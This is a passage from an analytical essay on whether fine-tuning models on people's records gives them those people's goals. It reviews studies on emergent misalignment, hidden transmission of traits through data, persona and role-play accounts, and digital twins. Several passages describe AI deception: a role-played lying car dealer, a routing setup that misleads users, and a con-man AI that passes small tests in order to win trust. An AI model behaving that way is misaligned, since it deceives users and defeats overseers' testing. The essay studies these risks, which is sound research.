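| GPT-4.1, 62 practical business and finance answers | −0.14 | +0.13 |
| Gemma 3 12B (a smaller model), economics answers | −0.04 | +0.09 |

Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects, so fine-tuning did more than cue a point of view the model could already express. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data weakened the effect. The left-leaning version still shifted on all ten political subjects, but the right-leaning version shifted significantly on only two.

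The models took on mixed political views rather than becoming uniformly right-wing or left-wing. The right-leaning model went along with academic-sounding claims about race and intelligence but resisted conspiracy theories. A model trained on snobbish answers about classical music moved right on some subjects and left on the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest that the models adopt specific personas that depend on details of the training data, though they don't know the mechanism.

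Even training on the balanced answers moved the model somewhat to the right, so part of the shift may come from the subject or the academic tone. On prompts that pushed for extreme left-wing views, the right-leaning version's extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.31, about as much as it did on right-wing prompts. Fine-tuning may simply have weakened the model's resistance to leading questions, although an extreme answer to a left-wing prompt isn't necessarily left-wing.

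No single economist held all the views that these models expressed. Suppose a real economist had written the 200 right-leaning answers, and that 70% of people who write such answers also oppose stricter environmental rules. A model that relies on what such people typically believe will predict that this economist opposes them too. That guess is reasonable without more information, but it will be wrong if the economist is among the other 30%, and nothing in the training data would correct it.

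A few facts may be enough to single out someone whom pretraining covered in detail. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The prompts all asked for the same unusual format, and when a later prompt asked for it too, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Few grant officers are famous enough for this, so a model trained on the officer's decisions would probably adopt the character of a general type of person instead. A model that adopted the character of a development economist might switch to bed nets when they became cheaper, while one that adopted the character of a cautious administrator might stay with clinics.

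### Explanations that don't need a character

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. In one version, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt. When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. This may be because the instruction had already made Spanish likely, so the model had little left to learn about using it. For example, if an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, the loss on that word falls from about 4.6 to 0.05.

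Tan and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for insecure code. An instruction that described the errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. On the persona account, the instruction explains the insecure code, so the code is no longer evidence about the Assistant's usual character. They suggest more generally that less surprising data put less pressure on the model to change. Both explanations fit, since Spanish spoken on request is unsurprising and doesn't show that the speaker normally uses it.

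Tan and colleagues also found some misalignment after training on odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. The persona account would be more convincing if researchers named the character before running the experiment, because it's easy to think of a suitable one once the result is known. Here, for example, we could say that people with odd tastes are contrarians, and that contrarians give shocking answers.

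In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used a misaligned model to generate number sequences and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Fine-tuning on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. It's hard to see what sort of character a list of numbers would suggest, so fine-tuning must sometimes spread traits in another way.

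Even some of the results on ideology may reflect associations between words more than a political outlook. Graham and colleagues found that models trained on right-leaning answers also preferred turning right, stirring clockwise and the starboard side of a ship, though the models showed no new preference between east and west.

Values can also shift when the data have no obvious slant. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *VISA* that fine-tuning on math, medicine and law changed models' scores on a test of values. A change in such scores is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a model has picked up a character from the data. The evidence is stronger when a matched control dataset has no such effect, as with secure code.

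### How early a model's stances form

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when such changes occur in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during their later training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They measured a model's values by its average stance on each topic.

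Supervised fine-tuning set most of these stances, and did so early. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability neared its peak after 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a dataset of model-written instructions and answers, raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points. Each shift matched the majority stance in the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these stances were a side effect.

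The next stage of training, preference optimization, usually changed the model's stances little. In this stage, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The two answers in the standard datasets usually took similar stances and differed in style, so Bhatia and colleagues made pairs whose answers took opposite sides. Training on pairs that favored support raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points with one common method. Its stance hardly changed with another method, which penalizes large departures from the fine-tuned model. The early stances therefore last partly because later training data seldom favor opposing ones.

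This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model says about contested subjects, but weaker evidence that it changes the model's lasting values. A model that supports immigration in an essay might not choose the policy that admits more people when it has to divide a budget. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test such choices, and neither did the economics experiment, which measured opinions and preferences. Since the models' stances tended to follow the mix in the training data, the models may have learned little more than how often to take each side.

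### Models that describe what they learned

A fine-tuned model can sometimes describe its new behavior, even if the training data never do. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions such as whether to take a guaranteed $50 or a 50% chance of $100. In one dataset, the answer was always the riskier option, and in the other it was always the safer one. The questions avoided words such as "risk" and "safe". The researchers then asked each model to describe its attitude to risk in one word:

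| Model | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on risky choices | Bold (54%), aggressive (23%), reckless (20%) |
| Trained on safe choices | Cautious (100%) |
| Not fine-tuned | Balanced (34%), cautious (29%), calculated (11%) |

The models could also use this information indirectly. One prompt said that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, then asked about photosynthesis. The model trained on risky choices was more likely to answer in German.

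So the models had learned a general description that covered all the choices, but they applied it too widely. A model trained on risky choices tended to describe the user's friend Lucy as fairly risk-seeking too, though less so than itself. Adding examples in which other people made ordinary choices almost eliminated this, even for people who weren't in the examples. The first dataset apparently hadn't made clear whose trait it was.

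"Bold" describes a pattern of choices, so it fits a habit of picking the gamble as well as it fits a goal. A second experiment involves something closer to a goal. In a game called Make Me Say, one player tries to get the other to say a secret word without using it or giving it away. If the word is "ring", the first player might bring up jewelry or the planet Saturn. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on dialogues in which the first player succeeded. Neither the aim nor the word appeared in these dialogues.

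The resulting models won more often than the original GPT-4o did when given explicit instructions. When asked which of 100 words they wanted the user to say, they assigned the right word an average probability of over 90%. They did worse on questions about the aim of the game, but still clearly better than the original model.

These dialogues are much more informative than the grant officer's record because the player reached the same outcome by a different route each time. Since the models also won new games, they seem to have learned a goal and not only particular moves. But the researchers didn't test what the models would do if the outcome became worthless. A model might have kept steering the user toward the word even after being told that it would now lose if the user said it.

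A model's description of its own policy also can't show which of several goals it has learned if they all fit the training data. A model fine-tuned on the officer's decisions might answer "I fund clinics" or "I save children's lives". Both accurately describe the 200 decisions, and a model that keeps recommending clinics after nets become cheaper could give either answer.

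## Models fine-tuned on the records of real people

Researchers made up most of the data in the narrow fine-tuning experiments, so there was no real person whose goals a model could have learned. Records of real people are messier, because people contradict themselves, change their minds and leave out most of their reasons. Some groups have fine-tuned models on such records. Others have put a person's data in the prompt without changing the model's weights (its parameters). Only the fine-tuning experiments directly test what fine-tuning teaches, but the prompting experiments show how much a model can work out about someone from similar data.

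### Ten years of one person's messages

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used a volunteer's archive of private messages, which covered about ten years and contained more than 72,000 messages. They tried to make Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, answer as the volunteer would. They compared three approaches:

- Fine-tuning changed the weights. The researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, because training all the parameters made the model much worse.
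- Lookup left the weights alone. For each question, software found a few relevant old messages, by a search or through an organized memory, and put them in the prompt.
- Hybrid versions combined fine-tuning with lookup.

Half of the 60 test questions were everyday chat, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently. The other half asked for the volunteer's views, such as whether they cared more about facts or opinions when reading news. Judges saw the volunteer's real answer mixed in with the models' answers and ranked them by how likely each was to be the real one. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile.

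The strangers preferred one lookup version's answers to the volunteer's own, but the friends picked the real answers most often. Sounding like a plausible person was therefore much easier for the models than sounding like the volunteer. Among the models, the friends ranked the hybrids highest, then fine-tuning alone, then lookup alone. Fine-tuning alone beat lookup alone in 61% of comparisons.

Fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, and lookup helped more with opinions. When asked about big and small cities, the volunteer preferred big ones because you meet all kinds of people there. The fine-tuned model's answer was that both had their appeal, followed by the same question back. The answer from a hybrid of the two methods was that small cities were too slow. This matched the volunteer's preference but not the reason for it, and someone who wants to meet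 people won't always make the same choices as someone who gets bored.

This is the most direct evidence about training on one person's outputs, and it suggests style is easier to learn than opinions. But it comes from one volunteer and a small model with few trainable parameters. A larger model might have retained more of the opinions. The friends may also have relied on style when they ranked the answers, which would favor fine-tuning.

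Adding older messages made one hybrid's wording more like the volunteer's, up to about eight years of messages. Beyond that, the resemblance declined slightly, possibly because the volunteer had changed since writing the oldest ones. Such changes would also make goals harder to learn, since a ten-year record may contain decisions that served goals the person no longer has.

Some projects aim mainly to reproduce a person's style. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tunes GPT-4.1-mini on an individual's conversations, annotated with the timing and rhythm of their speech.

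### Ten million choices by sixty thousand people

Much more data is available if the model doesn't have to copy a single person. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the records of 60,092 people, who had made more than 10 million choices in 160 psychology experiments. Each record was a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions. The loss counted only the person's responses, so the training was a form of behavioral cloning.

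They then measured how well Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't trained on. The table shows the average loss per choice, so lower is better. In the first row, 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Psychologists' model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
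| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task, three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets in a well-known experiment called the two-step task. In the original story, a participant picks a spaceship, lands on a planet and looks for treasure. Each ship usually flies to one planet but occasionally to the other. Suppose a ship flies to its less usual planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone acting from habit will pick that ship again, while someone who plans will pick the other ship, because it goes to that planet more often.

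When Centaur played the spaceship version by itself, some of its runs looked purely habitual, some looked purely planned and others were mixed, as with real participants. So cloning can teach a model to behave like someone who plans, at least on a task covered in its training. But Centaur learned the range of behavior in a population. Nobody asked it to pursue one particular participant's goals, and in most of these experiments the participants had much the same goal, such as getting points or treasure.

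A follow-up paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), again found that Centaur predicted people better than its base model did on tasks outside its training. It also found that the usual training for turning a language model into an assistant made models slightly worse at predicting people. A foundation that fine-tunes a chatbot on the grant officer's decisions may therefore start from a slightly worse model of people than it needs to.

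### What Centaur can do without the instructions

If Centaur matches people's choices because it has learned their goals, it should do badly when it doesn't know the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted choices best. They deleted the instructions in one condition and replaced them with an order to always answer J in another. In the most extreme condition, they deleted everything except the sequence of the person's choices.

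Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with the false instruction, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. But it always did better with the true instructions, so they did affect its predictions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the tasks and relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers.

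The false instruction is weaker evidence than it looks, because Centaur was trained to predict what people did, and the transcripts showed people who were plainly not pressing J every time. A good predictor should infer that they weren't following the order. The condition with only the choices is more convincing, because a list of letters doesn't state what anyone was trying to achieve. A model could predict the grant officer's next decision in the same way, from a list with "clinic" repeated 200 times.

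In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about how the two-step task works, without fine-tuning them on it, and these models came close to Centaur's accuracy. Matching people's choices on this task therefore doesn't require training on people's choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more generally that Centaur is on its way to becoming a model of behavior that leaves out cognition. That may be a fair criticism of Centaur as a psychological theory, but it doesn't settle what goals such a model can learn, since a goal in the ordinary sense is itself a pattern in behavior.

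In another experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short descriptions of good or bad acts while keeping most of the words. The table gives the average moral ratings by people and by GPT-4o-mini, a small model without special fine-tuning, before and after the rewording. Negative ratings mean the act was judged wrong.

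| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.9, then +0.5 | −3.9, then −3.8 |
| Closing an elevator on an elderly neighbor | On an elderly mosquito | −2.4, then +1.2 | −3.5, then −3.3 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | Before buying food for one's children | +2.6, then −0.3 | +3.7, then +3.8 |

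Schröder and colleagues also found notable differences between people and Centaur, even though Centaur was fine-tuned on human responses. Newer models would probably account for the mosquito, but the result still matters for testing goals. A prompt in which clinics no longer save anyone may differ from the officer's old files by only a few words, and a model that reacts mainly to the familiar words will still recommend a clinic.

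### Acting without a person to follow

Centaur predicts a person's next choice given all their earlier ones. Suppose someone picks the left option 55 times and then the right option 45 times. A rule that repeats the person's previous choice predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly. But if the rule is used to generate the choices, it repeats its own previous choice and never switches.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem by letting Centaur play on its own. In one task, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20% for 50 rounds, and then the two swapped without warning. People usually notice and switch within several rounds. Centaur switched only weakly on average. In some runs it kept choosing the old option to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama without the fine-tuning switched more like people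 do, although it was worse at predicting a simulated learner's next choice in the same task.

Of these studies, this one came closest to changing the means to a goal. Its test was easier than the rats' because Centaur saw after every choice whether that choice was rewarded. Centaur's failures suggest that training on people's choices can strengthen the tendency to repeat a choice more than the tendency to seek the reward. But Centaur did switch in some runs, so its failures don't prove that it had learned only habits.

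The researchers also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task outside its training, in which a hidden rule changes without warning. Centaur kept following the old rule much more often than people did. In a task about when to explore, it didn't share people's tendency to explore more when more rounds were left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as much as people in that task and explored in a similar way. The two groups of researchers summarized its choices differently, and a model can apparently match people's average scores without adapting as they do.

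### Copying how people choose

*Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) uses process measures, which describe how people choose, because two people can get the same score in different ways. In a gambling game with four decks of cards, for example, the researchers measured how often a player stayed with a deck after winning and how often the player left it after losing.

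The researchers fine-tuned five models of different sizes on human choices in three tasks. For each measure, they calculated the distance between a model and people by dividing the difference between their averages by the typical spread. For example, if people stay with a winning deck 60% of the time, a model does so 52% of the time and the spread is 20 percentage points, the distance is 0.40.

| Fine-tuning method | Distance from people on the trained task | On the other tasks |
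|---|---|---|
| Predict each human choice | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Predict each choice and match the process measures | 0.22 | 0.66 |

For comparison, Centaur's distance was 0.44 across the three tasks, and three leading chatbots from 2025 scored between 1.07 and 1.65. So ordinary fine-tuning on choices made the models much more human-like in ways the loss did not measure. Less of this similarity carried over to other tasks. A program trained to tell people from machines classified 42% of the fine-tuned models' sessions as human on the task they were trained on, but only 17% on the other tasks. That was no better than the chatbots, whose sessions it classified as human at most 20% of the time.

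Training directly on the process measures improved results on the trained task, but the advantage mostly disappeared on other tasks. This suggests that a model trained on the tests for a goal may learn to pass those tests and little else. The study covers only three tasks, and three of its four authors work at the company Proof of Human.

Process measures also don't measure goals. Two players who both want to win money may differ in how quickly they leave a losing deck, and a model that matches one of them exactly may only be mimicking, in the psychologists' sense, how that player chooses.

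### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a model set up to answer new questions as a particular person would. Most twins get all their information about the person from the prompt, with no change to the model's weights.

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people by giving GPT-4.1 a prompt with all of a person's answers to 500 questions about their personality, background, abilities and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to apply for a certain job.

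Across the outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins had perfectly reproduced how people differed from one another, and 0 would mean that they hadn't reproduced this at all. The twins' accuracy, measured by how close each answer was to the real one, was 75%. That sounds much better, but Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, set out how little of it came from the personal data:

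| Source of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with all 500 answers | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 facts such as age and income | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with nothing about the person | 73.4% |
| Random answers | 62.9% |

If most people give a similar answer, a model can be accurate by giving that answer for everyone. For one outcome in Peng's study, the full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but the accuracy only from 89% to 91%. The personal data therefore taught the model something about how people differ. A standard machine-learning method needed answers from about 180 people in each new study to do as well.

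The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on the participants' answers, but it did no better overall than the best prompted version. They tried Centaur as the underlying model too, but the results were unsatisfactory, perhaps because the questions were in a format unlike the one it was trained on. So the lack of fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the disappointing results.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with data from a long-running German survey. They included up to several hundred of a person's answers in the prompt and asked the model to predict that person's answers to 183 other questions, without changing the model's weights. With 500 participants and three open-weight models, the best correlation was 0.59 and the best accuracy was 78.8%. When the prompt included all the available information, a raw list of past answers gave higher accuracy than a written summary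 of the person.

This is a large improvement on 0.20, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The German figure is the best of 60 combinations of models and settings, while Peng's comes from a standard setup. The German questions also came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt, and it's probably easier to predict one survey answer from hundreds of others than to predict someone's response to a new experiment.

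Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe twins that J. S. Park and colleagues made from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, again by putting the transcripts in the prompt. The researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person answered the same questions two weeks later. Twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins based only on demographic facts. On economic games, the interview-based twins scored 0.66. The games are closer to the grant officer's problem because they involve choices and not only opinions.

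A few facts about a person may not help a model predict that person. In their 2026 follow-up, Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores to the prompts for thousands of experimental sessions, but this made almost no difference to how well models predicted the individual's choices. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' judgments of someone's personality stayed close to the population average, though GPT-4 did better on some traits.

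Training on many people may have the same weakness. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), models trained on behavioral data matched the spread of answers in a population well, but general-purpose models were better at predicting individuals. A foundation that pooled the records of 1,000 grant officers might get a good model of grant officers in general and still not know what a particular officer wanted.

It may be easier to tell a model what someone values than to have it infer this from records. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) stated values in prompts, such as one asking a model to imagine being a person who greatly values power. They then compared the links between values and behavior in the model's answers with the links psychologists have found in people. The average correlation was 0.59 when the prompt stated the value and 0.42 when the model had to infer it from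 a completed values questionnaire in the prompt. These figures describe simulated populations, not real individuals, but they suggest that one sentence from the officer about what the grants were for could be as useful as many recorded answers.

### The tests for a goal that nobody ran

Most of these studies measured how closely a model resembled people. To find out whether it had a particular person's goal, the researchers would have needed to change the means of reaching that goal, block the usual route, or make the usual result worthless, and then compare the model's choice with the person's.

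| Study | Where the human data were | Changed means | Blocked route | Worthless result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Weights, prompt or both | No | No | No |
| Binz and colleagues, Centaur | Weights | Partly: an added option | No | No |
| Liu and Ding | Centaur's weights | No | No | No |
| Namazova and colleagues | Centaur's weights | Partly: the better option changed | No | No |
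| Schröder and colleagues | Centaur's weights, for one of the models | No | No | Partly: some rewordings removed the harm |
| Rmus and colleagues | Weights | Partly: a hidden rule changed | No | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Prompt, plus one fine-tuned version | No | No | No |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Prompt | No | No | No |

The partial tests involved either goals the experimenters had set, such as winning points, or moral ratings of other people's acts. None tested an individual's own goals.

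Such a test wouldn't be hard to set up with Guo's volunteer, who likes big cities because of the people. The researchers could offer a choice between a job in a small town full of foreign students and a job in a big city, on a closed site where they would see only the same five colleagues. If the volunteer's goal is to meet people, they should choose the small town. The volunteer would have to answer before the fine-tuned model does, since they might have other reasons for liking cities. The researchers would also need to ask the model before fine-tuning, as a control.

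### A proposal to emulate one person

In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the writer Gwern Branwen proposes models that would emulate one user's personality, values and preferences, not just their messages, and work on that user's behalf. The user would decide what is worth doing and could trust the model to do it because it would have the same goals. Branwen has founded a startup to build these models.

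Branwen argues that putting a person's data in the prompt won't be enough. Companies train their chatbots into a fixed character that interferes with imitating anyone else, and Branwen finds that recent models imitate his writing worse than GPT-3 did in 2020. A prompt is too short to hold everything relevant in someone's life. Examples in a prompt mostly draw out solutions the model has already learned, so they work badly for a person unlike anyone in its training data. A model with fixed weights also doesn't learn permanently from corrections.

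The proposed solution is to keep fine-tuning the model as new data arrive, mixing in some old data so it doesn't forget other skills. The model would also ask its user questions chosen to be as informative as possible. Branwen thinks people's values differ in relatively few ways, so the answers to the right questions could reveal more than millions of words of ordinary writing.

Guo's results are a problem for the first part of this plan, because fine-tuning helped more with style than with opinions. Branwen expects ordinary fine-tuning to have this kind of problem, because a model tends to memorize each statement in one form and may not recall it when a question is worded differently. The remedy would be to add paraphrases of the user's statements and commentary on what they mean. But a model would write much of that commentary, and if it wrongly attributed the officer's 200 grants to a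 love of clinics, further training would reinforce the mistake.

The questions are the best part of the proposal because they can present situations missing from the record, such as a fall in the price of nets, but it is hard to know what to ask. Branwen suggests training several versions of the model and using them to estimate its uncertainty. If all the versions had learned from the same record that the officer funds clinics, they might all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, and the officer would not be asked.

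There are no results yet. In the summer of 2026 Branwen was planning a prototype, a model of under 100 billion parameters fine-tuned on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. One test would be how well it predicts recent held-out comments. This has the same weakness as testing the foundation's model on 50 held-out grants, because a model could predict the comments from habits of thought and phrasing alone. Another test would be whether it can turn a one-sentence idea into an essay that Branwen would publish unchanged. That is harder, but it still doesn't measure what the model would do with the user's money or passwords.

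Branwen writes of today's chatbots, "Just because the AI understands, doesn't mean it cares." The same could be true of a model that predicts its user perfectly. Asking the officer about nets would help train the model, but the foundation would have to save other questions for testing it.

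## Whose goals a fine-tuned model has

Suppose the foundation tests its fine-tuned model in diagnostic situations, and the model always recommends the program that saves the most lives per dollar. We might then say that the model has the officer's goal, but that could mean any of three things:

- The model represents the goal. It contains information about what the officer wants and can use it to predict the officer's choices.
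- The persona acts on the goal. The character that the model enacts makes choices that tend to save lives.
- The system has the goal. Its choices tend to save lives whatever character it is enacting.

### An actor with a dagger

An actor who plays Macbeth understands Macbeth's ambition well enough to guess what he would do in a scene Shakespeare never wrote. On stage, the actor also acts on that ambition, and could improvise a new way to take the throne if another actor missed a cue. But the actor doesn't want to be king of Scotland. We can tell because the actor stops scheming when the play ends and wouldn't stab anyone with a real dagger.

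Similar tests would work for the model. The table shows what to expect if nets now save the most lives and an opera house saves none.

| Test | Only represents the goal | Persona acts on it | System has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what the officer would fund | Nets | Nets | Nets |
| Make its own recommendation as the foundation's adviser | Could be anything | Nets | Nets |
| Spend real money while playing an opera lover | Opera house | Opera house | Nets |
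| Continue a story in which a coin toss decides between nets and an opera house | Even odds | Even odds | Nets more often |

The third test has to use real money because a system that wanted to save lives could still convincingly imitate an opera lover when nothing was at stake.

### Role play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) distinguish the characters a language model plays from the simulator, which is the network plus the software that samples text from it. They argue that a character can appear to have beliefs and goals, but that the simulator has none of its own and there is no true voice behind the characters.

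They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up and asks for the object, then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A tester could also ask the foundation's model several times why it funds clinics. If it sometimes mentions children's lives and sometimes the board, it probably hasn't settled on either goal.

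A character's apparent goals can still be tested through behavior. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat both, the dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. If the chatbot were just making things up, its answers would vary at random, so lies that fit what each buyer doesn't know are evidence of a goal.

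Distinguishing a model's goals from those of the character it is playing helps with prediction, because a conversation can push a chatbot into a different role, and the old character's goals may then disappear. Shanahan and colleagues largely accept the objection that it hardly matters whose goal it is if the system acts on it. They note that someone tricked into sending real money would take little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. A more serious limitation is that their account is about models that have only been pretrained. They say that the line between simulator and character may start to break down after reinforcement learning, which most chatbots have now had.

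### Predicting people without being like them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that it is a mistake to see language models as imitators at all, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone compiling a list of products and their prime factors can pick 101 and 103 and multiply them to get 10,403. If the list gives the product first, a model has to factor 10,403 to predict what comes next.

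People also make mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to work out which ones they will make. An actress who correctly guesses and performs your errors doesn't thereby become as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models trained on this task ended up thinking as humans do. On this view, a model could predict the officer perfectly without sharing any of the officer's goals.

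One objection is that people are predictors too, since brains constantly predict what the senses will detect next. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* says that emphasizing prediction confuses levels, because people are predictors as much as AIs are. When a reader raised a similar point, Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the essay that it was arguing against the idea that models trained on human text can't learn abilities humans lack. The argument succeeds against that idea, but this narrower claim doesn't establish what goals a model has.

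*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, discusses the actress comparison. The pessimist says that predicting what nice people say doesn't make you nice, just as predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk, and that being drunk would only make the predicting harder. The optimist replies that predicting the answers to arithmetic problems does involve doing arithmetic. Small networks trained on some problems of this kind have learned a procedure that also solves new ones. The optimist adds that an actress has goals before she takes a part, whereas a language model is just the model, not an agent that contains a model of someone.

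The pessimist's best answer is that a very capable system will need a general ability to search for plans, which could serve any goal, and that nothing guarantees the system's model of a nice person will determine which goal the search serves.

An actress can play a drunk while sober, but if she adds numbers correctly on stage, she is really doing arithmetic. For a grant adviser, I think having a goal is mostly like doing arithmetic, at least if a goal is just an outcome that choices tend to bring about. A model that works out which program saves the most lives, and reliably recommends it, is already pursuing the goal of saving lives in its role as adviser. It might not pursue that goal in other roles.

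Some of those situations are hard to test. The pessimist compares a deceptive AI to a con man who repays a $5 loan so that you will lend him more. Small loans can't expose him, and a foundation can't safely test him by handing over its whole endowment.

### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues, who set out the persona selection model, leave open whether the network has aims of its own besides those of the Assistant. They describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs the character but has no aims of its own.

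The best argument for the operating system view is that training tends to reuse what is already there. Adapting a character learned in pretraining is easier than building a new agent. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses. Chatbots also show few signs of their own agenda when they aren't playing the Assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file.

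The main objection is that networks can learn to pursue goals without copying them from a character. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go from networks that started with random weights. As developers use more of it on language models, it may give the models goals that don't belong to any persona.

Marks and colleagues also report a test much like the coin toss in the table. A user's message asks the model to solve a simple probability problem if a coin lands heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favored the result that led to the task it preferred. Before this later training, the same model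 typically gave about even odds.

A pure predictor of text shouldn't do this, so later training must have changed more than the Assistant's own lines. But the result isn't much evidence for a shoggoth, because the preference was the Assistant's own. Defenders of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the matter.

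They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism called a router chooses which character answers. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened there, so no character lies, but the system still misleads the user.

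The foundation's model could do something similar. It might answer the staff as someone who wants to save lives and answer the board as someone who loves clinics. The system as a whole would then be trying to please whoever was asking, even though neither character would be. A tester who talked to only one character would miss this, so several different people should ask the same question.

### The case for copying what people do

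Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and one proposal is to have them copy people. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would.

Christiano nevertheless thinks the proposal has a serious flaw, because a machine often can't do exactly what a person does. For example, a person teaching a robot to stack blocks might succeed 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knock the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

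| What the robot does | How often the person does exactly this | Chance of matching the person on a given trial |
|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | Never | 0% |
| Half slow stacking, half failing | Never, and 5% | 2.5% |
| Always fails | 5% | 5% |

By this measure, the best imitation fails every time. The behavioral cloning loss has the same problem, since it doesn't reward slow stacking, which the person never did. We would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but to choose that, it needs information about what the person was trying to do.

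Language models mostly avoid the physical version of this problem, but they may still be unable to match the thinking behind a person's words. If a small model can't do the officer's cost calculations, its closest imitation might be to copy the officer's hasty decisions, or to write calculations that only look right.

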